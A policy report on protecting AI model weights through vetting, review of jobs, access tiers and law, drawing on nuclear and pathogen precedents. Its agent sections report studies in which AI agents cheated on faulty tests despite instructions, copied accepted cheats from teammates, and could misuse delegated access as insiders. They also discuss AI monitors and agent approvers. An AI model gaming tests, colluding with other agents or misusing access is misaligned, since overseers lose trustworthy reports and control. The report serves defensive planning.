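Suppose researchers submit 1,000 jobs a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each. Reviewing everything would take 50 staff hours a day, or full-time work for about six people. If 98% of the jobs belong to types that the security team has already approved, only 20 need review, which takes one hour.

| Share of jobs in pre-approved types | Jobs left to review | At 3 minutes each | At 30 minutes each |
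|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 hours | 500 hours |
| 90% | 100 | 5 hours | 50 hours |
| 98% | 20 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 99.8% | 2 | 6 minutes | 1 hour |

The company should spend some of the saved time on better reviews, since three minutes is probably too short to understand an unfamiliar program. Spending half an hour on each of the 20 remaining jobs would take ten hours a day, still only a fifth of the time needed to glance at every job.

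But 980 jobs a day would now run without anyone reading them, so an insider would try to misuse a pre-approved type. A thief could exploit a single flaw in such a type many times. Each new type saves researchers time but gives an insider something else to probe. Nevo suggests that a company might want 50 kinds of internal interface. If each had a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. With ten kinds, it would be about 10%.

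The security team therefore needs to examine each type far more thoroughly than a daily reviewer could. At 40 hours each, 50 types would take 2,000 hours. The company would recover that time in about 41 days, since it saves 49 hours of review a day. It would have to re-examine a type whenever someone changed its code, and it should retire types that few people use.

A pre-approved type of experiment should also let researchers change only certain settings, such as the test questions or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). If a researcher can supply her own program as a setting, the company has in effect approved any program. Every type should have output limits, so that a flaw the security team missed would leak weights only slowly.

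Researchers may find the wait more annoying than the review itself. At level 4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before approving a proposed change to the code that controls access to weights, so that several people have a chance to object. That is reasonable for code that changes rarely. But if the same delay applied to experiments, a researcher who needed to run eight successive versions of one would wait more than a week. The company could aim to complete ordinary reviews in an hour or two and keep the long delay for changes to the access controls.

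### What researchers might lose

RAND's experts were most divided over the measures at levels 4 and 5 that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Nevo says some employees complained in the interviews about having to use only pre-approved code. These are opinions and predictions, so they are weak evidence of how much research would slow down.

The software that researchers rely on is another obstacle. At level 5, RAND would restrict a company to programs written in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post, guesses that a list of all the software that researchers use at a frontier company would be longer than the post itself. Partly for this reason, its author expects reaching level 5 to take a very long time. The tiered scheme requires less, but the company would still have to rebuild its interpretability tools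 to run on the cluster without giving users the weights.

Safety research could suffer more than product development. Training and serving are repetitive, so they fit pre-approved types of work well. Someone investigating why a model deceives its users may need a new kind of experiment every day and would spend more time waiting for reviewers. If only a few people could look inside the model, fewer could notice sabotage or dangerous behavior. A manager could also use the approval process to delay research that might embarrass the company.

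RAND argues that well-designed interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity, because they let a company limit raw access to weights without stopping the work. This is persuasive for fine-tuning and evaluation but less so for interpretability. Developers could reduce the harm to safety research by giving safety teams their own reviewers and building interfaces for them early. They could also let researchers appeal a denied access request to someone outside the product team.

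Limits on access to weights also don't have to stop researchers from sharing ideas. Governments and defense companies often divide secret work into compartments, so that people know only what their own task requires. *AI Security Priorities* argues that clearances or similar vetting could help AI companies do this. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that research ideas are spread across many employees. Separating those employees would interfere with the conversations where they find mistakes and improve each other's work. A company could put the weights in a compartment and still let its researchers discuss most results freely.

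### Access for outside testers

Most outside testers have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot see inside it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026). This carries the least risk to the weights, but testers can try only a limited number of questions and may misjudge why the model gave a particular answer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers need to see inside models partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested, which makes its answers less informative.

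*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, divides testers' access into three levels. The lowest is black-box access. The middle level adds partial information about the model's internal state and lets testers fine-tune the model. The highest includes the weights, the training data and the developer's own test results. The paper draws on discussions with 39 experts and had Google's support.

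These levels match the tiers fairly well. Black-box testers would be interface users. Testers at the middle level could run pre-approved jobs on the developer's cluster. At the highest level, they would submit their own code for review or use a secure reading room, and their names would go on the monthly list. The developer would not send them the weights, just as RAND's level 3 gives no outside service access to them.

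The monthly list would address what Hurel and colleagues call access persistence, the danger that a tester's account stays open after the contract ends and someone else uses it. The developer also needs to vet individuals at the testing company, since approving the company doesn't vet the people it hires later.

Vetting outside testers creates a conflict of interest that vetting employees does not, because a developer could call a critical tester untrustworthy and ask for someone friendlier. An independent body could do the checks instead, and several developers could accept the result, much as nuclear plants rely on one another's background checks. Each developer could still object to a particular tester but would have to give that body its reasons.

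*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) describes two further difficulties. Testers who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Deeper access also takes time from the developer's security staff, who may have little to spare or no experience of hosting outsiders.

The European code of practice adds some pressure to solve these problems. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories commit to giving independent testers "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internal components where appropriate. The code doesn't define "sufficient", so a developer can still use security as a reason to give testers little access. Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who warn that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

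### Agents with a person's access

AI agents now write much of the code at AI companies and can run jobs themselves, often through the account of the engineer who started the agent. When one of these jobs loads the weights, the log records that the engineer loaded them, although she may never have read the code that did it.

Existing rules on insiders mostly overlook AI agents. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) found in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that most US government policies on insider threats define an insider as a person or as personnel. Yet an agent with access to secret files can leak or damage them, by mistake or because it pursues a goal nobody intended. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to treat such agents as insiders.

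*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes one way to keep a person responsible when agents help scientists run computations. Its platform links each agent's actions to a user. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's project without asking, but the user must confirm every job before the agent submits it. An AI developer could likewise let agents edit project files but require a user to confirm each job that loads weights.

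The user's confirmation would not satisfy a two-person rule, because the agent works for her and she may have told it what to write. A user and all her agents should count as one person, and the second approver should be someone who doesn't direct any of those agents.

Each agent should also have its own account, tied to a named employee, so that the log records whether the employee or the agent acted. The agent's permissions should be narrower than the employee's and expire when the task ends. An engineer on the raw-access list would then not pass that access to every agent she started. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests further tests. If an agent starts a second agent, a reviewer should be able to read what the second one is permitted to do. Canceling a task should stop actions already under way. Most current systems fail the last test, which is that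 no permission should depend on the agent being truthful about its intentions.

Background checks make no sense for a model, which has no past employers or debts to check. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing it in realistic conditions for misuse of its access, monitoring it continuously, and defining in advance which behavior would end that access. The developer would need to repeat the tests for each new version. It would also need to withdraw access from every copy if one copy failed, since all copies share the same weights and probably the same faults.

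Agents will also add to the review load. If they raised the number of jobs from 1,000 to 10,000 a day and 98% still fitted pre-approved types, reviewers would have 200 jobs a day to check, which would take ten hours at three minutes each. To get back to one hour, the company would need 99.8% of jobs to fit.

### Could an agent be the second approver?

With that much to read, a company might be tempted to let an agent approve jobs. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for an approval to count as a separate safeguard. Someone who takes over the requesting agent must not also be able to produce the approval, and the approval must state exactly what it allows. Software can enforce both conditions, but it is harder to ensure that the approving agent's judgment is independent.

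Vaid ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). He gave them programming problems with one faulty test, which no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. In the model he used most, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

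An approver that behaved like those teammates would add almost no protection. If two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat in about one case in 200. If the second cheated 94% of the time after seeing the first cheat, both would cheat in about one case in 15, which is barely better than a single agent.

The agent that Vaid assigned to review other agents' work did much better. It used the same model as the workers but approved only one of 172 cheats. This suggests that an agent told to check work can be a good reviewer of other agents, even those running the same model. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, and a human insider would disguise a theft more carefully than these agents disguised their cheating.

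Cheating spread even when it was caught. Of 172 workers that saw a cheat in the shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. An AI developer should therefore keep rejected requests away from other agents, although Vaid has not yet tested whether this helps. Starting each review with a fresh agent might also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. Fresh agents that had only the earlier agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate among agents with no such history.

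Models also differ in how they respond to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Using a different developer's model as the reviewer might reduce shared faults, but the company would have to show its code to a rival or run a weaker open model itself. The differences between models may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. His own experiments all used programming problems, and none involved permission to access weights.

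A person should remain the second approver for copying weights, granting raw access or changing the controls. An agent could read each request first and block it or point out what looks wrong, but it should not be able to grant the request. Agents would be more useful for the 980 jobs a day that nobody reads. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), OpenAI already uses an AI monitor on about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. Such a monitor can't replace advance approval, because a thief with a fast connection may be able to copy a compressed model in under 30 minutes. On a cluster with strict output limits, the same delay would leave the security team plenty of time to act.

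## What happened when biology laboratories considered the same rules?

Scientists who study dangerous pathogens publish openly, recruit from abroad and often work in universities. From 2008 the US government considered putting them through a reliability program like the one the military uses for nuclear weapons. This is the closest precedent for applying nuclear personnel rules to AI research.

### The anthrax letters

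In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and members of Congress. Twenty-two people became infected, and five died. When the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, it concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone. His job gave him access to anthrax. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to indict him, so no court tested the evidence.

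Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained, according to a government summary quoted by the Harvard National Security Journal (2010). But a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove his guilt (NPR, 2011). The committee also concluded that the flask was not the direct source of the spores, in a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel (2011). If the spores descended from it, somebody must have grown and purified at least one new batch. The thief would then have needed only a tiny sample, too small for its loss to show up in an inventory.

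A federal judge also authorized a nine-member panel, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's mental health. Its chairman said that Ivins already had a long history of mental illness when he began working at the institute in 1980, and that this would have disqualified him from holding a Secret clearance if anyone had known, Good Morning America reported. Ivins had left the illness off his medical forms, and officials did not follow up on his troubling behavior, according to The Washington Times (2011). The army told CBS News that it granted him a security clearance in September 2004, almost three years after the letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

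Unlike an employer, the panel knew whom the FBI blamed and had read mental health records that it could get only through a court order. Its members also rejected the idea that bioterrorists fit a profile, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). The case therefore supports following up on worrying behavior more than it supports screening everyone. Even if the FBI blamed the wrong man, there was still a failure to follow up on his behavior.

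### The case against a national program

Before the attacks, federal rules on these pathogens mostly covered shipping. Congress then required any organization holding "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that most threaten people, animals or plants, to register with the government. Everyone with access must also pass a Security Risk Assessment, in which the FBI searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction, a dishonorable discharge or commitment to a mental institution.

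By September 2009, 388 organizations had registered and 13,609 people had clearance, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). The government had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, or 0.6%. The low rejection rate could mean that the check was too lax, or that laboratories had already turned away unsuitable people.

Under the check, a single disqualifying fact, however old, also barred a biologist permanently, whereas a nuclear plant's reviewing official weighs a person's whole record. Appeals could correct only factual errors, and 22 of 58 succeeded, so about one in nine of all rejections was apparently a mistake. The National Research Council recommended that appeals also consider the circumstances.

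After the FBI named Ivins in August 2008, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether to do more. In its 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, the board supported improving the existing check but called a national reliability program unnecessary.

The board's first reason was that the government had already tightened the rules on select agents since 2001. It also saw little evidence that further vetting would identify insider threats. It listed the qualities it wanted in staff, such as emotional stability and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, and looked for ways to measure them. It found that some were extremely hard to measure objectively and that there was no agreed way to turn test results into a decision. It called credit checks "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that ranged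 from graduate students to tenured professors.

The National Research Council also decided against adding credit checks, because many students carry heavy loans and many foreign scientists have no American credit history. It cited a study of about 170 American spies in which money was the only motive for 74% of those who began spying in the 1980s, but for only one person who began after 1990. Nuclear plants, by contrast, must check every applicant's credit.

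NSABB also feared losing scientists. Talented young researchers could choose a less regulated subject, and the work might move out of universities or abroad. The country would then have fewer people developing vaccines and treatments, which the board thought could do more harm than an insider. Cutting pathogen researchers off from other scientists might even make an insider attack more likely.

These fears rested mainly on opinion and anecdote. At the board's public meeting, some laboratories with stricter rules said that recruiting had become harder, and one speaker described "culture shock" among new staff. NSABB rejected vetting measures for lack of evidence but did not hold its own predictions to the same standard. Most of its voting members were scientists, and at least one helped run a laboratory that would have had to comply. The government had also not briefed the board on how the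 army had vetted Ivins.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) heard from a member of the behavioral panel before it finished its *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* (2011). The guidance still advised against the broad use of mental health assessments, drug tests, credit checks and polygraphs.

It preferred ordinary good management, in which employers phone an applicant's current supervisor instead of relying on letters and share performance reviews with one another. Staff could also give up access temporarily without penalty, for example during an illness or a divorce. An AI developer could likewise let engineers suspend their own raw weight access. But people at the 2009 meeting warned that losing a project can derail a graduate student's career, and an engineer whose work depended on the weights might be just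 as reluctant to give up access.

The National Research Council looked to airlines for a way to make reporting easier. Pilots worried about a colleague's stress or conflicts at work can talk to trained union volunteers, who are independent of management and keep no written records. The council recognized that a reporting system designed for safety is harder to apply when the behavior may be criminal. Such a system would suit an exhausted engineer better than a suspected thief, because security staff would need to know about a theft at once.

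### A second person in the laboratory

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) made no formal recommendation on a two-person rule in 2009, but people at its public meeting called the rule expensive and hard for small laboratories to follow. In 2011 the board advised the government not to mandate one and to let each laboratory decide based on its own risks.

The fullest argument against the rule came from the directors of all the major US laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, used for viruses such as Ebola. LeDuc, Holbrook and colleagues (2009) point out in *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* that several people usually work near one another during the day. The rule would matter mostly at night and on weekends, when a second person would have to enter just to watch. That person would face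 an unnecessary risk of infection, and the one doing the work might hurry or lose concentration.

The directors preferred cameras, which let staff outside the laboratory watch a person move around inside it. Freezers can also record who opens them. But a camera may not show what is in a tube, and a recording can prevent a theft only if somebody recognizes the theft in time.

The directors did want two people present for some dangerous jobs, such as handling monkeys or climbing ladders. According to ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, the manual also keeps a two-person rule for high-containment facilities. So whether a second person makes a laboratory safer depends on the task.

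Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, disagreed in The Scientist's *How to fix biosecurity?*, arguing that cameras combined with a two-person rule would probably have prevented the anthrax mailings. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents* include a chart of the hours Ivins spent in the laboratory at night, when a two-person rule would have made the most difference. Ivins also worked at biosafety level 3, one level below the laboratories whose directors raised the safety objection. But Ebright's claim depends on a colleague noticing Ivins take a sample or grow extra spores, which might have looked like his normal work.

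The safety objection mostly does not apply to AI, because someone who approves a job that uses model weights can read the code at a desk with no risk of infection. The rule would still take up a second person's time, but a large AI developer has far more people to draw on than a small university laboratory.

### The Tier 1 rules

Both advisory bodies had complained that the government applied the same security rules to more than 80 agents, even though some were far more dangerous than others. In July 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to identify the most dangerous ones. The resulting rules, published in October 2012, placed these in a group called Tier 1, which includes anthrax, Ebola and smallpox.

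In addition to the FBI check, a laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent must judge whether each person is suitable before granting access. It must keep assessing people afterward and train them to report their own and their colleagues' problems. These requirements went further than NSABB had advised in 2009, but the government left most of the details to the laboratories. The table compares the requirements with the nuclear rules now in force.

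| Element | NRC rules | Tier 1 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Reviewing official weighs the FBI record | FBI check against fixed disqualifying facts, then the laboratory's own assessment |
| Credit history | Required | Laboratory decides |
| Psychological test | Required at power plants | Laboratory decides |
| Random drug tests | Required | Laboratory decides |
| Reporting of worrying behavior | Required, with training | Required, with training |
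| Two-person rule | For weapons-usable material | Not required |

The duty to keep assessing people addresses the army's failure to follow up on Ivins's behavior. The check before access might still have missed him because he concealed his illness.

AI rules modeled on Tier 1 would be less strict than the nuclear rules but stricter than laws such as California's SB 53, which lets a developer decide whether to vet its staff. The government would check staff against its own databases, and each company would have to run a suitability program that inspectors could examine, though two companies could still reach opposite decisions about the same engineer.

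The main federal changes in 2025 concerned organisms and experiments rather than staff. In January the government stopped listing the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a disease of livestock and people, as select agents. In May President Trump ordered limits on federal funding for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous.

### Effects on research

Some laboratories gave up pathogens before the rules tightened. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001 because of security concerns. The number of registered organizations fell from 388 in 2009 to fewer than 300 by 2015. The Tier 1 rules may have contributed, but the government also shortened the select agent list in 2012, so some laboratories no longer needed to register.

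The best measurements come from Dias and colleagues (2010), who counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress imposed controls in 2001 and 2002. The number of papers and authors grew, although many scientists had feared a decline. But authors left the field faster than those who studied a comparable unregulated bacterium, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in federal research money.

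The laws probably account for only part of that increase. The government greatly increased funding for the field after the attacks, and new laboratories take years to produce results. The number of papers may also have grown more because of this funding than because the rules did no harm. The study predates Tier 1, so it cannot show the burden of suitability assessments. It does suggest that strict access rules need not shrink a field if funding is generous, which is relevant to AI because its leading developers are rich.

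### How far pathogens resemble weights

Pathogens are a better comparison for weights than plutonium is in one important way. A scientist can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, so counting the stock does not reveal a theft. Weights are even easier to copy, and a stolen copy is ready to run on suitable computers. A pathogen thief still has to keep the organism alive, grow it and find a way to spread it. The National Academies note that laboratory workers may know how to grow these organisms but not how to turn them into weapons.

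The case for guarding the original is also stronger for weights than for select agents. NSABB stressed that most select agents occur in nature, in soil or infected animals, so even a perfectly secure laboratory would remove only part of the danger. A secret model's weights have no natural source, so until a rival builds or releases something comparable, a thief has to take them from the developer or from someone else who holds a copy.

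AI developers can slow the theft of weights by limiting outgoing data, but biology laboratories have no equivalent for a vial that fits in a pocket. Someone growing anthrax also has to handle it, so laboratories rely heavily on the character of their staff. An AI developer can prevent most researchers from copying weights and reserve intrusive vetting for the few who can copy them, as in the tiered scheme for AI staff.

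NSABB's objection about cost is weaker for AI developers. The 388 registered organizations had an average of 35 cleared people each, and the board noted that most universities lacked the staff to run psychological testing or handle the privacy problems the testing raised. A frontier developer may have hundreds of people to vet, but it can afford to hire specialists for this work.

AI companies may face a greater risk of losing staff than biology laboratories do. A biologist who dislikes the rules can switch to a harmless organism but may have to abandon years of work. An AI researcher can take nearly the same job at a competitor, so if only one company adopted strict vetting, it could lose people to the others. A rule covering every frontier developer in a country would remove that problem domestically, but researchers could still move to companies abroad.

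Delays would also hurt AI research more than biology. Bacterial cultures take a day or more to grow, so a biologist may barely notice an hour's wait for a second person. An AI researcher may run several experiments in a day. If vetting took six months, a new engineer could spend much of a model's useful life waiting for access to it.

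## Could governments make these rules mandatory for AI staff?

Congress has given pathogen laboratories and nuclear plants access to FBI checks on their staff, but it has passed no such law for AI developers. A mandate would have to satisfy the US Constitution, employment law and, for staff in Europe, data-protection law. Many employment laws restrict checks that a company chooses to run but allow the same checks when another law requires them. A mandate could therefore let AI developers run some checks that they can't run today.

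### Who can see an FBI record?

Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1986, requires nuclear operators to fingerprint people who will have unescorted access. Under the NRC's regulation 10 CFR 73.57 (reproduced by FindLaw as of January 2025), the operator sends the fingerprints to the NRC, which passes them to the FBI and returns the results. The operator pays the NRC both the FBI's fee and a processing fee.

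The regulation also allows the operator to use a record only to decide on access. The operator may not reject someone solely because of an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal, or one more than a year old whose outcome is unknown. Before making a refusal final, it must show the person the record and allow at least ten days to begin a challenge. If the person disputes an entry, the operator must wait for the FBI to confirm or correct it.

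Without such a law, an AI developer can hire a screening company to search court records, but the search can miss convictions in places the company didn't check. An engineer can also request her own FBI record, though the FBI provides these records mainly so that people can review and correct them, not for hiring in the United States.

A state could require FBI checks for AI staff without new federal legislation. Public Law 92-544, passed in 1972, lets a state authorize these checks for a type of job if the US attorney general approves the state's statute. The results go to a government agency, not to a private employer. If California required checks for people with raw weight access, a state agency would have to screen the records and tell the company who had passed.

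### Constitutional limits on tests and questions

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not cover tests that a private company gives its staff on its own initiative, but it may cover tests given under a federal regulation. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug and alcohol tests for railroad crews. Federal rules required tests after serious accidents and allowed them after certain safety violations. The Court treated even the optional tests as government searches because the government had strongly encouraged them.

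It then upheld the tests without requiring a warrant or any suspicion of the individual worker. It reasoned that an impaired crew member could kill many people before a supervisor noticed anything wrong.

A second decision on the same day, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab*, is closer to the problem of guarding weights. The Customs Service wanted to test employees moving into jobs that involved intercepting drugs, carrying guns or handling classified material. The Court upheld the tests for the first two groups by five votes to four. It agreed that the government could test people to protect "truly sensitive information", but it sent the question of testing the third group back to a lower court because that group included baggage clerks and messengers, and the Court could not tell whether they would see anything secret.

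Courts have generally accepted drug testing at nuclear plants. In *Rushton v. Nebraska Public Power District* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld testing for workers with access to a plant's protected areas. In *IBEW Local 1245 v. NRC* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld random tests even for clerical and warehouse workers at the Diablo Canyon plant because they had unescorted access. Both decisions rested on the danger of a radiation release, which has no equivalent at an AI company.

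*Harmon v. Thornburgh* (1989) offers AI regulators a better precedent. The federal appeals court in Washington allowed random drug tests of Justice Department employees with top secret clearances, but not of all the department's criminal prosecutors. A court might also allow random tests of the few engineers who can copy weights. It would probably be more skeptical of testing a whole research staff, especially after *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down Georgia's drug tests for political candidates because the state had shown no concrete danger. Drug test results from nuclear workers are weak evidence that drug use would endanger weights.

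The government has more freedom to ask questions. *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) concerned contract employees at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory whose jobs weren't sensitive enough to need a clearance. The government asked them about recent drug use and any treatment for it, and sent their references a form with open-ended questions about the employees' honesty, finances and mental stability. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some private information. It still upheld the questions unanimously, partly because the Privacy Act limits what the government may do with the answers. That act generally doesn't cover a private company's files, so a mandate for AI developers would need its own confidentiality rules.

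Questions about associations are riskier if an answer leads to automatic exclusion. *United States v. Robel* (1967) concerned a machinist at a Seattle shipyard who belonged to the Communist Party. The Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for members of Communist organizations to work at defense facilities, because it applied regardless of the person's beliefs or the sensitivity of the job. A rule barring every engineer with ties to a foreign organization might fail for the same reason. Letting a reviewing official weigh those ties would be easier to defend.

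### The same check, voluntary or required

The table compares what a private developer in California may do on its own with what it could do if federal law required the check.

| Check | Voluntary | Required by federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Only after a conditional job offer; screening companies generally can't report convictions more than seven years old | Both limits have exceptions for required checks |
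| Credit history | Allowed for some jobs, including many with access to trade secrets | Allowed |
| Psychological test for mental disorders | After a job offer, if everyone entering that job takes it; later, only if job-related and necessary | The requirement can be a defense against a discrimination claim |
| Polygraph | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Still banned, unless Congress changes the polygraph law |
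| Test for off-duty cannabis use | Employer can't penalize someone for inactive traces | State law gives way to the federal requirement |
| Citizenship | Employer can't prefer citizens to most green-card holders, refugees or people granted asylum | Allowed where a law, regulation or government contract requires it |

Title VII, the main federal employment discrimination law, treats citizenship and national origin differently. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not by itself forbid a company from requiring citizenship. It does forbid discrimination based on national origin, so a developer would break the law if it refused weight access to everyone born in China, including US citizens. Title VII makes an exception for jobs with security requirements under a federal statute or executive order, but only for people who have not met those requirements.

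Immigration law separately protects the groups listed in the table from discrimination based on citizenship. It does not give most people on temporary work visas the same protection, though some courts have allowed noncitizens to sue under an older civil rights law. A company trying to obey security rules can violate these protections. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had combined export-control checks with work-authorization checks and asked green-card holders for documents the law did not require.

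In disability cases, courts look at what a psychological test measures. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that a common personality test was a medical examination because it could reveal mental illness, even though the company said it used the test only to assess work skills. A developer that wanted to give engineers such a test every five years, as nuclear plants do for critical jobs, would have to show a business need. Federal rules let an employer defend a test on the ground that another federal law requires it. The Americans with Disabilities Act also expressly lets employers enforce the NRC's drug and alcohol standards, but has no such clause for AI.

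The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from asking staff to take lie detector tests. An employer investigating a specific theft may still ask an employee to take one if the employee had access to what was stolen and the employer reasonably suspects them. The Act also allows federal agencies to test some defense and intelligence contractors. The polygraph is poor at screening for spies, so a regulator would lose little by leaving the ban in place.

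California has protected workers' off-duty cannabis use since January 2024. An AI company can still forbid use at work and test for impairment, but it cannot act on a urine test that detects only inactive traces of earlier use. The protection does not cover jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance. An engineer who uses cannabis on weekends could therefore keep her job under a company's own security policy but lose it if the government began requiring background investigations for her position.

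Another California law requires employers that use outside investigators to explain what an inquiry will cover, get the candidate's written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Just Security reports testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee that this law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because the witness thought an employer should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. Congress could override the right to a copy for a few sensitive jobs. If a government agency kept the evidence instead, the candidate would have trouble correcting a mistake.

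### Criminal-record checks in Europe

European law is stricter by default. Under Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization may process data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards. Employee consent usually does not solve the problem, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

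The EU's highest court has applied these limits even to an oral request. In *Endemol Shine Finland* (2024), a production company had asked a Finnish court whether a contestant had a criminal record. The EU court ruled that answering aloud from the Finnish court's files would count as processing personal data.

A company that signs the EU's code of practice may promise background checks that it cannot carry out in the same way in every country. National laws could fix this. Germany's Atomic Energy Act provides a model by requiring a government authority, rather than the employer, to check the reliability of people who work at nuclear sites.

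In the UK, where Google DeepMind is based, any employer can ask a job applicant for a basic criminal-record certificate, which shows convictions that the law does not yet treat as spent. More detailed checks are available only for listed types of work. An employer commits an offense if it tries to get around this limit by making applicants request their own police records under data-protection law. Parliament or ministers would need to add AI work to the list before a developer could get the more detailed checks.

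### Foreign-born researchers and clearance delays

The most common practical objection is that a citizenship rule could exclude many of the people who build frontier models. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A more recent count found that 38% of researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences worldwide had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. AI companies don't publish such figures for their own staff. Many of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers in the United States have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the rule would exclude fewer than 70%, but probably enough to damage any US developer.

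Export law already treats AI staff differently depending on their citizenship and immigration status. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export." If a license is needed, the employer must apply for each person separately and keep them away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Green-card holders are exempt. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, rumors spread that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had lost access. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, he has a green card and so fell outside the ban.

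This division is a poor guide to risk because it covers a trusted engineer on a work visa but exempts a citizen with heavy debts. It can also affect the developer's customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a customer may have to stop its own foreign employees from using a controlled model, even indirectly through an automated agent.

Nuclear plants vet workers strictly without banning foreigners. The access rule lets operators approve foreign applicants, and 10 CFR 73.57 forbids operators from using an FBI record to discriminate by national origin. But an FBI check reveals little about someone who arrived a year ago. If the country they came from won't share police records, or might falsify them, the reviewing official has to decide with less information or turn away people who have done nothing wrong.

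Delays would be easier to control if the rule covered few people. The tiered scheme for AI staff would put about 70 people in the two groups that need full vetting. If a fifth of them left each year, the company would need to vet 14 replacements a year. About nine people would be waiting at any time if the check took eight months, and about one if it took one month. If the government instead required the full check for a staff of 2,000 with the same turnover, an eight-month check would keep about 267 people waiting.

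Starting a program would still create a backlog, because everyone would need vetting at once. The NRC faced this in 2012, when it extended fingerprint checks to research reactors. It let people who already had access keep it until their authorization came up for renewal. AI developers could do the same for existing staff, but any who pose a threat would keep their access until they were vetted.

### Privacy and whistleblowers

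A vetting file lists a person's debts, arrests, illnesses and foreign relatives, which a foreign intelligence service would want to know before trying to recruit her. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Officials attributed the theft to China. An AI developer that collected similar files would create a second target for theft, in addition to its model weights.

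The nuclear rules reduce this danger in some ways. A plant must keep an FBI record for only a year after the person's access ends, though it must keep other vetting records for at least five. Unless the person consents, the plant may share these records with few people other than those who need them to decide on access. An AI company could go further by having an outside body hold the files and send the company only the result.

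Managers could also use security as a pretext to punish someone who raises safety concerns. If an engineer complained that a model was unsafe and then lost her weight access because of "questionable behavior", an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the security concern predated her complaint. Behavioral observation increases this risk because it relies so heavily on colleagues' judgment.

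In the nuclear industry, section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects workers who report safety problems. A worker who is punished for a report has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the company to reinstate her and pay lost wages and damages. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If the department takes more than a year to decide, she can go to federal court. The NRC can also fine the operator.

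Unionized nuclear workers may also be able to take access disputes to an outside arbitrator. The access rule requires only a review inside the company, but in *Exelon Generation v. Local 15* (2012) a federal appeals court held that the rule does not stop unions and operators from using arbitration. Few AI engineers have a union that could negotiate this protection.

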